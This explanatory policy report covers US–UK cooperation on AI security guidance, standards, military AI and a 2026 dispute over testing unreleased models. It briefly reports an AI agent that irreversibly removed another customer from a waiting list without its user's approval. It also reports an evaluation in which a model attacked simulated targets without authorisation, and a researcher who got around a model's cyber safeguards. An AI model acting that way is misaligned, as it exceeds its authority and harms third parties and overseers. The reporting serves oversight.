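During secure operation and maintenance, when a system is in use, providers should treat a major update like a new version and test it again, because a small change to the data or prompts can alter how the whole system behaves.

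The advice on deployment also comes close to a rule on pre-deployment testing. Providers should release a model only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation", such as attempts by testers to break it. But the agencies did not say who should do the testing or what result should stop a release, and they left tests of safety and fairness out of scope. A developer can follow this advice by testing its own model, so Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without early access for AISI did not by itself go against the guidelines.

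The agencies were firmer on responsibility. They wanted providers of AI components to answer for the security of users further down the supply chain, who can rarely inspect the components themselves. Seventeen companies and research bodies contributed to the text, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Their help probably made the advice more practical, but it also gave them a chance to object to anything they found too demanding.

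### Later guidance and who signed it

The agencies have since added more detailed advice on particular subjects. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), led by the US National Security Agency, expands the last two stages of the 2023 guidelines for organisations that run AI systems built by others. It emphasises protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, because a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. The agencies recommend keeping the weights in an isolated store and allowing access only when two authorised people are involved.

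NSA's *AI Data Security*, published a year later in 2025, lists ten practices for protecting the data behind AI systems. One is to sign the original dataset digitally and have each person who revises it sign the new version, which makes tampering easier to spot. The agencies also suggest that organisations using outside data or models consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that they know of no compromised data in what they supply.

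This document takes its definition of AI from an American statute and refers readers to NIST for details on encryption, storage and risk assessment. A British company that followed advice bearing the NCSC's name would therefore be following American technical standards. The 2023 guidelines, by contrast, drew on both NIST's framework for secure software and the NCSC's own.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers computers that control physical equipment, such as those in power stations and factories, where a mistaken output can damage machinery or injure people. According to CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025), the first principle is that operators should understand the particular risks AI brings to these systems.

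In the most recent guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies advise organisations to introduce AI agents gradually, give them only low-risk tasks, restrict what they can access and keep people in charge of them. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent.

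| Subject and date | Lead or first-named agency | Countries taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI systems, November 2023 | Britain's NCSC, with CISA | 18 |
| Running AI systems, April 2024 | NSA | The Five Eyes |
| Data security, May 2025 | NSA | The US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand |
| Industrial systems, December 2025 | CISA | The Five Eyes, Germany and the Netherlands |
| AI agents, May 2026 | Australian Signals Directorate | The Five Eyes |

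Each of the later documents involved far fewer countries than the 18 in 2023. A small group of agencies that already trust one another can agree on a text faster and can probably go into more technical detail. But a government that did not help write the advice has less reason to promote it at home.

Britain took part in all five but led only the first. American and Australian agencies have led most of the work since, so it is less of a US–UK project than it was in 2023. Canada is missing from the data security guidance, which gives no reason. Its absence suggests that one member can stay out without holding up the rest.

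### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies issued a joint warning about attackers who use AI. The six agencies were CISA and the NSA from the United States and one from each of the other Five Eyes countries. The earlier guidance was mostly advice to technical staff on protecting AI systems. In the new warning, the agencies asked boards and chief executives to protect the rest of their organisations' systems.

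The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Their main concern was speed. When someone finds a flaw in a piece of software, its users have a limited time to install a fix before criminals exploit it, and AI is shortening that time. They asked organisations to:

- disconnect systems that do not need to be exposed, and limit access to the rest
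- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer receive support
- tighten controls on who can log in to critical systems
- rehearse their response to a breach, on the assumption that one will happen

The agencies acknowledged that these measures were not new. They also urged organisations to use AI themselves to find weaknesses earlier and notice unusual activity. Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) issued its own appeal to Canadian organisations.

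The statement sets no deadlines, even for installing urgent fixes. When Information Age's *Call to action* asked how Australian companies should approach adopting AI, a spokesperson for the Australian Signals Directorate pointed to advice the agency had already published. The statement's value lay mostly in who signed it. A security manager who has spent years asking for money to replace old systems may find it easier to get once six agency heads have told the board the same thing.

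The timing was awkward for Washington because American officials were urging allied organisations to defend themselves with AI just after their own government had cut those organisations off from some of the best AI available. Homeland Security News Wire's *Spy Agencies Say AI Can Help Combat AI Cyber Risks* noted that the statement came little more than a week after American action had led Anthropic to block access to Mythos and Fable. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says* reported that security experts had protested in an open letter that limiting access to Fable put defenders at a disadvantage.

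### From a British code to a European standard

Britain also built on the 2023 guidelines independently. The NCSC presentation *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* lists them as the first stage of a longer project. Research and talks with other governments followed, and then a public consultation in 2024 on a draft code.

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Ministers always meant it to become the basis for a global standard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said in *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that it would submit the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) for this purpose, then change the British code to match the resulting standard.

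ETSI is based in France but is not an EU body, so Britain kept its place there after Brexit. The institute first turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, whose 13 principles break down into 72 points an organisation can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. National standards organisations then voted to approve a full European standard, IoT Insider reported. ETSI published it in December 2025 as EN 304 223.

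The standard has five stages, one more than the 2023 guidelines. The added stage is secure end of life, as HTN's *New ETSI standard outlines baseline cyber security requirements for AI models* (2026) noted. The 2023 guidelines mentioned retiring old systems only briefly, as part of planning for a system's whole life.

Estonia's standards body adopted the text with effect from 31 December 2025, and Slovenia's followed in January. National bodies generally have to adopt European standards, so these adoptions are weak evidence of demand in either country. Under some EU laws, regulators presume that a product complies if it meets particular standards. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for EN 304 223, so companies that follow the standard probably do not benefit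 from such a presumption.

The American contribution to the ETSI standard appears to have been indirect. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) names two foundations for the standard, the British code and the guidelines that the NCSC wrote with CISA. Britain wrote the code and brought it to ETSI, though American companies can join ETSI and may have taken part in drafting the standard.

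This is one of the clearest examples in US–UK work on AI of a standards body turning joint work into a wider standard, as happened with screw threads. The process took about two years, and Britain led it largely without the US government, even though CAISI's brief is to secure American dominance of standards.

### Signs of use

Other governments have circulated the advice. Singapore's cyber agency put the 2023 guidelines on its website the day they were launched. Australia's cyber agency issued the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2024) in Tok Pisin, one of the main languages of Papua New Guinea. The translation shows that officials wanted people to read the guidelines, but not that any developer changed its practice.

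The agencies also rely on their own earlier work. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI agent that had removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out its user's request. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The directorate cited the earlier guidance on agents, which had warned that an agent may take a shortcut its user never intended. The example suggests that the guidance had identified a real problem, but it is not evidence that organisations were following the advice.

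Citations in procurement rules, laws or audits would be stronger evidence, because a supplier that ignored the guidance might then lose a contract or fail an inspection. Australia's Information Security Manual is binding in this way on the country's government agencies. iTnews reported that an update shortly before the June statement included the principle that systems should be secure by design. The joint guidance also calls for this, but the principle is older than the AI guidelines, and iTnews did not say that the manual took it from them.

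Courts and regulators can also give voluntary advice more weight. After a breach, an investigator may ask whether the company took reasonable care, and published advice from several governments is an obvious standard to use. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) warned the law firm's clients that compliance expectations around AI agents would grow, and advised them to keep records they could defend later. Law firms have an interest in giving such warnings, but a company that takes this one seriously will act much as if the guidance were binding.

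### Why the agencies kept working together

The agencies kept issuing joint guidance despite considerable political trouble. They published the data security document three months after the two governments refused to sign the Paris statement, and they released the guidance on AI agents while most of the technology deal was paused.

The most likely explanation is that the work costs little and threatens nobody. The agencies already exchange far more sensitive material under intelligence arrangements that go back to the 1940s, and the same criminals and hostile states attack all five countries, often through the same software. The agencies can publish advice without new money or any company's permission. The advice also suits an American administration that objects to regulation, because it deals with security and leaves companies free to decide whether to follow it.

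The channel's survival is also less impressive because little was at stake. Unlike pausing the technology deal, refusing to co-sign a document on data security would have put almost no pressure on Britain, and it would have deprived American organisations of useful advice.

The American agencies do not issue all their AI security warnings jointly with allies. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models, meaning that they trained their own models on the outputs of American ones. The announcement names no allied agency (NSA, 2026). The American agencies may have wanted to move quickly, and the victims were American companies. Even so, the announcement suggests that they are more willing to share authorship when a threat faces every ally than when it mainly concerns the American lead in AI.

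### What voluntary advice cannot do

Cost is the main obstacle for companies. According to the 2023 guidelines, building secure systems takes "significant resources" throughout a product's life. A developer that pays for this may lose business to a rival that does not, especially since customers can seldom tell which product is more secure. A law could impose the same cost on both companies, but the agencies can only argue that spending early avoids expensive redesigns. That may not persuade a company in a hurry to release its next model.

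A government could close part of this gap without a new AI law by requiring its suppliers to meet the ETSI standard. That would give Britain some influence over companies that want public contracts, but less over a large American developer with customers worldwide.

The advice does not restrain the governments that publish it either. In June the United States signed a statement praising how the Five Eyes share information on cyber threats, yet in September the White House interrupted AISI's access to new models.

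## Military AI: a declaration, AUKUS and the 2026 defence partnership

Governments have more control over AI in their own armed forces than over commercial models, because they write the contracts and give the orders. Since 2023 the United States and Britain have worked together on military AI mainly through an American declaration on responsible use, trials with Australia under the AUKUS pact, and a partnership between two defence AI offices that Britain announced in September 2026. The declaration has stalled since Donald Trump returned to office, but the practical work has continued and may settle more of the rules.

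### The American declaration

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and issued the final version that November. The declaration contains ten measures that states "should" apply to their "military AI capabilities". Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that this phrase covers much more than weapons, including payroll software, intelligence analysis and systems that advise commanders. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration.

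The main measures are about testing and control. A state should give each system an explicit, well-defined use and test it rigorously for that use throughout its life. Armed forces should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the riskiest systems, and anyone who uses or approves a system should understand its limits well enough not to trust it automatically. States should also take steps, such as legal reviews, to make sure they use AI in line with the laws of war.

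The requirement for a defined use makes the other requirements easier to apply. Testers cannot judge whether a drone's recognition software works until someone has decided which vehicles it should recognise, and in what terrain and weather.

The declaration has no legal force and bans no weapon. It sets no scores or thresholds for testing, so each government decides what counts as rigorous. Under its narrow transparency clause, a state's own defence staff should be able to audit how its systems were built, but Steene and Jenks stress that outsiders need not have the same access.

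Much of the declaration's text came from existing American practice. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles and note that NATO's wording is very similar. As an example of senior oversight, they cite a Pentagon directive that requires officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. A country that carried out the declaration would therefore be copying parts of the American system.

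By 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The total reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted that the first list did not include China, Russia, Israel or Ukraine, which are among the countries most likely to use such systems in war. Britain endorsed the declaration that November. Steene and Jenks credit allies with helping to develop the declaration but do not say which ones, so Britain's influence on the wording is unclear.

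The February version of the declaration asked states to keep humans involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the final version in November dropped this request. Britain, France and the United States had already jointly promised to do so in 2022.

The endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Washington does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, but its priorities have clearly changed. Just Security found that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, and that its main restriction is that AI use must be lawful. The endorsing states had also promised to publish information about how they were carrying out the measures, but without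 meetings they are under little pressure to do so.

### Summits and votes

Britain and the United States took the same side on military AI until 2025, and have often taken opposite sides since.

| Text | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Wrote and endorsed it | Endorsed it |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed it | Endorsed it |
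| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Voted against | Did not vote against or abstain |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Voted against | Co-sponsored it |
| REAIM pathways document, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Signed |

More than 60 countries, including China, signed the first REAIM text, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. China rejected the second, mainly because of a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. At the third summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, including Britain, France, Germany and Canada, The Straits Times reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Delegates said tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign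 anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some also disliked endorsing more concrete policies.

The 2026 text is more specific than the American declaration. REAIM (2026) asks states to keep audit trails, create ways to report incidents, consider crisis communication channels and name a national official for responsible AI. It omits the passage on nuclear weapons that China had rejected. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, found that the text adopted only two of the five core recommendations from an expert commission that the 2023 summit had set up.

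The 2026 defence partnership includes several ideas from the American declaration, such as legal reviews, training for operators, and testing for defined uses. If the declaration was their source, these rules have survived even though the United States no longer supports them. But NATO and several national governments had similar principles, so the drafters could have taken the ideas from elsewhere.

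The United States was also more isolated at the UN. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention once switched on. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the General Assembly passed the resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. The resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and mainly arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva. American diplomats objected that it could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology, Just Security reported.

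These votes suggest that Britain does not always follow the United States. It signed the A Coruña text without the Americans two weeks before both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Britain seems willing to disagree publicly with Washington on military AI, at least when a text is not binding and the disagreement puts no joint project at risk.

Britain and the United States are closer on whether the world needs a new treaty. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and in September 2025 a group of 42 called for negotiations on some kind of new agreement. Neither country joined them. No nuclear-armed state supported a separate UN resolution, proposed by Mexico, on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems.

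The United States and Britain still differ over details in the Geneva talks. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion, while most states wanted to remove it. The United States also argued that human control and judgement are useful for obeying the law, but that existing law does not require them. Britain was among the states that wanted to leave out the word "identify", so that the talks would still cover weapons that select a target without a separate identification step. The group's mandate ends in 2026, and a conference in November is due to decide what follows.

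### What the AUKUS trials did

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in 2021. Its first part will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second, Pillar II, covers other advanced technology, including AI and autonomous vehicles.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory organised the first AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon, in Wiltshire. The three countries operated drones and ground vehicles as a single group to search for and track military targets. Their teams also exchanged AI models and retrained some while the drones were in flight. The British government described both as world firsts.

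Retraining matters because a recognition model learns from labelled pictures and can fail when the scene changes. A model trained to find tanks in a desert may miss a tank under trees in Wiltshire. Engineers can label new pictures from the drones, train the model further and send the updated version to the whole group. If the vehicles belong to different countries, each vehicle must be able to run the model and read data in the same format, and each country needs permission to receive the updated model.

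In a later trial in Australia in late 2023, the partners tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic attack, including interference with their navigation. In early 2024, during a US Army exercise in California, drones from the three countries shared data so that commanders could find targets and respond faster. The partners also planned to use common algorithms on their P-8A submarine-hunting aircraft so that crews could process signals from one another's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop into the sea.

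These trials showed that three forces could share models in a controlled setting. They provide weaker evidence of how well the models worked, because the public announcements included no accuracy figures and few details about failures. The Llama exercise showed that measuring performance consistently is hard even without drones.

### Export controls and secrecy

Getting legal permission to share an AI model can be harder than transferring it. American arms export rules, known as ITAR, cover military software and technical data as well as weapons. A US company often needed a State Department licence to give a controlled model to a British partner, which might then need further approval to pass it on. If British engineers retrained an American model on their own data, the new version could still be subject to American control. These rules work less well for software that changes every week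 than for a missile that stays the same for years.

Congress eased US export controls for Britain and Australia in a December 2023 law, on condition that both had comparable controls of their own. The State Department confirmed in August 2024 that they met this condition, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. Approved companies and agencies in the three countries can now exchange many controlled items without a licence. The exemption does not cover transfers to a fourth country or a list of especially sensitive technologies.

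Government laboratories were already sharing models in the first trials, before the exemption, although staff had to arrange each exchange within existing agreements and approvals. The exemption probably matters more to companies, which have to share designs and updates for years if a trial leads to a product.

Australia changed its law to qualify, making it an offence to pass some controlled technology to foreigners without a permit. Britain created a general licence for exports to the US and Australia. This is a fairly clear example of conditional access, and unlike most US–UK work on AI, it produced binding law.

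Secrecy rules are a separate obstacle. American officials can mark information NOFORN, which means no foreign national may see it, even a British officer working in an American headquarters. An export exemption does not remove that marking. If engineers train a model on secret images, officials may classify the model too. Officials must also approve any connection between one country's secret network and another's. The AUKUS partners can change a licensing rule once for everyone, but officials often have to make secrecy decisions one document, model or network at a time.

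AUKUS and its joint projects have continued despite a large change in how the US government talks about international rules. When the three defence ministers met in London in September 2024, they promised to uphold the "global rules-based order", according to the UK government's *AUKUS statement* (2024). Just Security reported that the Trump administration later dismissed that idea in its defence strategy as a "cloud-castle" abstraction.

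### The partnership of September 2026

Prime Minister Burnham announced the newest arrangement at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, in a speech that also set out his plans for civilian AI. The arrangement links Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office at the Pentagon, which the US administration now calls the Department of War.

According to the UK government's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*, the two offices will deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster. The work should help Britain protect critical infrastructure "from sea lanes to air space" by detecting threats and deterring attackers. The government said the partnership would build on AUKUS but did not list Australia as a member.

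According to the same announcement, Britain and the United States fired a heavyweight torpedo from Excalibur, a 12-metre undersea drone built in Plymouth. Neither country had launched a torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before. The United States and Australia had developed the torpedo together, so the firing showed that equipment from all three countries could work together. The government did not say what part, if any, AI played in the firing.

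Both offices exist to make their armed forces adopt AI faster. Keir Starmer launched the British taskforce in June 2026. Its first jobs are to process intelligence data and help officers write military plans. It reports directly to the head of the armed forces and has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. At the Pentagon, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the AI office to measure how quickly it puts AI into use and report at least monthly. A separate team can waive requirements not set by statute, according to the US Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

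Buying quickly has a military purpose, because a slow buyer may equip its forces with outdated software. But two offices under pressure to deliver may agree on whatever test is quickest. The British government promised "trusted" systems without explaining who would decide whether a system deserved trust.

Business Quarter found that the government had published no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects for the partnership. Ministers have also not explained whether the work will include weapons, which country's testing rules will apply, or who will control a model both countries helped train. There may not yet be a finished agreement to publish. In his UN speech, Burnham said the two countries were "developing" the partnership and gave no further detail (Stan, 2026, *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership*).

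The UK government was more open about a similar deal with Ukraine a month earlier, publishing the *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) on 24 August, the day the two countries signed it. The deal gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). Military AI agreements evidently need not be entirely secret, even when one partner is at war.

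### How working together can set the rules

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces to operate together. It usually begins with practical matters such as radio frequencies, fuel nozzles and ammunition sizes. Once several forces have bought equipment that fits a common design, changing that design becomes expensive, and any ally that wants to join has to accept it.

Link 16, for example, is an American-developed radio network that lets aircraft, ships and ground units share the positions of friendly forces and targets. NATO made its message formats a standard. No treaty requires air forces to buy compatible radios, but those that want to take part fully in allied operations do, because a fighter without Link 16 is much less useful to a coalition. The United States also keeps considerable influence because it controls the encryption.

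AI could extend this from equipment to decisions. Suppose a British drone detects a possible target and alerts an American ship. The two navies must agree what the alert contains, such as the location, the type of object and the model's confidence score. They also need similar tests to ensure that a score of 90% means roughly the same thing on both systems.

The engineers writing the shared message format then have to decide whether each message must record that a person has checked the target. If it must, every supplier will build in a human check. If not, Britain can still require one for its own forces, but its drones may respond more slowly than its partner's. The engineers' technical specification could settle part of what diplomats have argued about in Geneva for years.

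Contracts would then spread the common specification, because a company hoping to sell to both forces would build to it and might offer the same product to other allies. American suppliers and buyers would have the most influence because the US defence market is much larger. Britain's best chance of shaping the specification is to join early, while the two offices are still choosing formats and tests.

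This effect has limits. Britain has joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, and the United States has not, yet their forces still fight together. The cluster munitions treaty expressly allows its members to operate with countries that have not joined. Allies can keep different rules by giving different orders to their own troops, but this is harder when a rule is built into shared software, because a country may not be able to change the software alone.

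### Rules without a public debate

A British government normally has to show Parliament a treaty, but it can agree a data format or a test with the Pentagon without telling MPs. Voters may learn that their armed forces have accepted a lower standard of human control only after something has gone wrong, and by then years of contracts may depend on that standard. Countries outside the alliance have even less say. Bruun and colleagues report that the UN secretary-general's 2025 summary of governments' views includes a related worry that military AI initiatives outside the UN could fragment the rules and undermine more inclusive talks.

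Defence officials can reply that parliaments do not debate technical details such as radio formats, and that publishing how a target-recognition system works would help an enemy fool it. Elected ministers remain responsible for the armed forces, and Britain must review new weapons for compliance with international law regardless of who helped build them. Allies whose systems cannot exchange reliable information may fire on one another or on civilians. Waiting for a treaty could mean years without common rules, judging by the pace of talks in Geneva.

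This reply justifies keeping technical details secret, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the partnership's purpose, budget and basic rules. The government could say whether the work includes weapons, what minimum testing a shared system must pass and when a person must approve its decisions, without revealing how any system recognises a target. Britain has already accepted the principle of such disclosure by endorsing the American declaration, whose supporters promised to publish appropriate information about how they carry it out. In A Coruña it also signed a text encouraging states to share their policies and oversight arrangements for military AI where national security allows.

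## The 2026 dispute over British access to unreleased American models

Two days after Andy Burnham announced the defence partnership, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Seventeen days later, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. American officials broke no formal promise to Britain, because neither the published clauses of the 2024 memorandum nor the Technology Prosperity Deal guarantees AISI early access to a model.

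Neither government appears to have published the request or the terms of the reversal, so parts of the story come from officials who spoke anonymously.

### How Washington took more control of releases

In 2024, Britain's AISI began testing before its American counterpart. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the American institute's work would build on AISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The American institute's first agreements with developers were non-binding memorandums, and those it added in May 2026, by then called CAISI, were also voluntary.

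In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The same month, the Commerce Department imposed binding export controls on Anthropic.

Anthropic had launched two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was meant for the public and had safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 was a stronger version of Mythos Preview, which only about 200 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to block both models for foreign nationals worldwide. Anthropic blocked them for all its customers, saying it had to in order to be sure of complying, according to SC Media's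 *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

The order came in an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. On ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explained that American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. He said the Biden administration had also controlled exports of some models, but had generally exempted foreigners in the United States from its controls on new technologies because it worried about the effect on American business.

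The directive made no exception for allies. As worded, it applied to British companies and to any AISI researcher who was not American. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a minister said AISI had had access to both models before their release. The immediate damage was therefore more to users than to testers. A peer said in the same debate that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes' notice.

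Foreign governments complained that the ban punished America's allies. The European Commission called security a "common problem" and warned against measures that discriminated against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

Many security specialists objected too. SC Media counted 126 signatures on an open letter, one of them from the chief executive of Sophos, a British security company. The signatories argued that the jailbreak only let users have the model check code for flaws, which defenders need to do, and that other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7, could do the same.

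Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick partly lifted it. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees, or its own foreign staff. Reddie considered the legal basis for the controls unsettled. The model stays on computers in the United States while people abroad use it over the internet, so it is unclear what the company exports.

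The administration used a softer method with OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Officials reportedly also approved the partners that received early access.

By July, technology companies and policy groups were worried about how little the government disclosed about its influence on model releases. MLex found that civilian and intelligence agencies appeared to lack coordination. In September, organisations from the left and the right asked the administration to publish the AI security framework it had declined to make public, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

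These events made it harder for companies to refuse informal requests. Anthropic had lost its newest products in an afternoon because of one letter from the Commerce Department, and every developer knew the department could send another.

### Mythos 5.1 and the American request

According to Minval Politika, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

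On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The model had looser safeguards than the company's public models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Anthropic said in its announcement that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access.

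Although the exclusion is well documented, the reason for it is unclear. A British government source told the Financial Times that some officials suspected Washington of asking Anthropic to withhold the model, a suspicion Minval Politika described as unconfirmed. Anthropic's wording implies that American officials had some say over who received the model, but it does not show that they told the company to exclude AISI. Anthropic was still open to outside testing, since on 9 September it promised wide access to an institute that had reviewed cyber incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor.

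AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons business committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

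De Zoete also wrote that AISI's relationships allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as Mint's *White House wants US review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported. The claim was careful, since it could be true even if AISI missed an important model.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham, who was promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety during his trip, met Trump in New York the same day. Burnham called for a "single set of global principles and standards", while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

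Politico published its report two days later. The request had come from ONCD, the White House's cyber policy office. Politico cited two unnamed people, one a senior administration official, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and the White House replied to neither outlet.

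ONCD very probably made the request. The American official defended it rather than denying it, and the British official had little to gain from confirming a false and embarrassing story. The reports do not establish when ONCD first made the request, whether it was in writing, or exactly which models it covered. ITPro linked it to the models released on 22 September, while most other accounts refer only to new models.

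The 17-day figure is therefore the time between two newspaper reports. If American officials were also responsible for the decision on Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

### What AISI kept, and how the request ended

The AI Security Institute (AISI) never lost all its access to unreleased American models. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September, the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. On 28 September, while the American request was reportedly in force, AISI published an evaluation in which Astra had attacked simulated targets through their software supply chain without authorisation. The request had therefore not stopped AISI from publishing unflattering findings about an American model. But the publication does not show that OpenAI was still sharing new models, because AISI had already done the pre-release testing.

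AISI could also keep testing models that were already on sale, but it might not get the internal documents or the versions without safeguards that companies had supplied for its earlier work.

The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. Developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

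Narayan, the AI minister, said publicly at Imperial College London the next day that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had been working with Washington and the developers to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release. The Tribune reported that he credited talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

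Narayan's statement settled less than the headlines suggested. The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed losing access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, and Narayan's use of "retain" was consistent with that position. The only model he named was Google's, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example could not show that either company had resumed sharing its new models.

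It is also unclear why Washington relented. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and the British government had a motive to press hard. The Trump administration was also changing its approach to AI safety. On 9 October its new AI task force said developers had to report security incidents involving their models, which Reuters took as a sign that Trump's resistance to binding requirements was softening.

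A more routine possibility is that American agencies had finished their reviews, since Politico described the request as lasting until then. In that case Washington would have given up little, and it could ask for the same delay with the next group of models. NDTV Profit described the October decision more strongly, as the end of a policy that required White House approval first.

When asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI could test the latest models. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight to follow, because ministers were preparing to push for international regulation.

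### Which models AISI has received

The public record is incomplete, partly because the government has chosen not to disclose some details. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI their latest models before release, Narayan answered in writing that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing. The table shows what officials and AISI have disclosed about the main models from the dispute and the period after it.

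| Model and developer | Did AISI have it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (June) | Yes | A minister's statement in the House of Lords |
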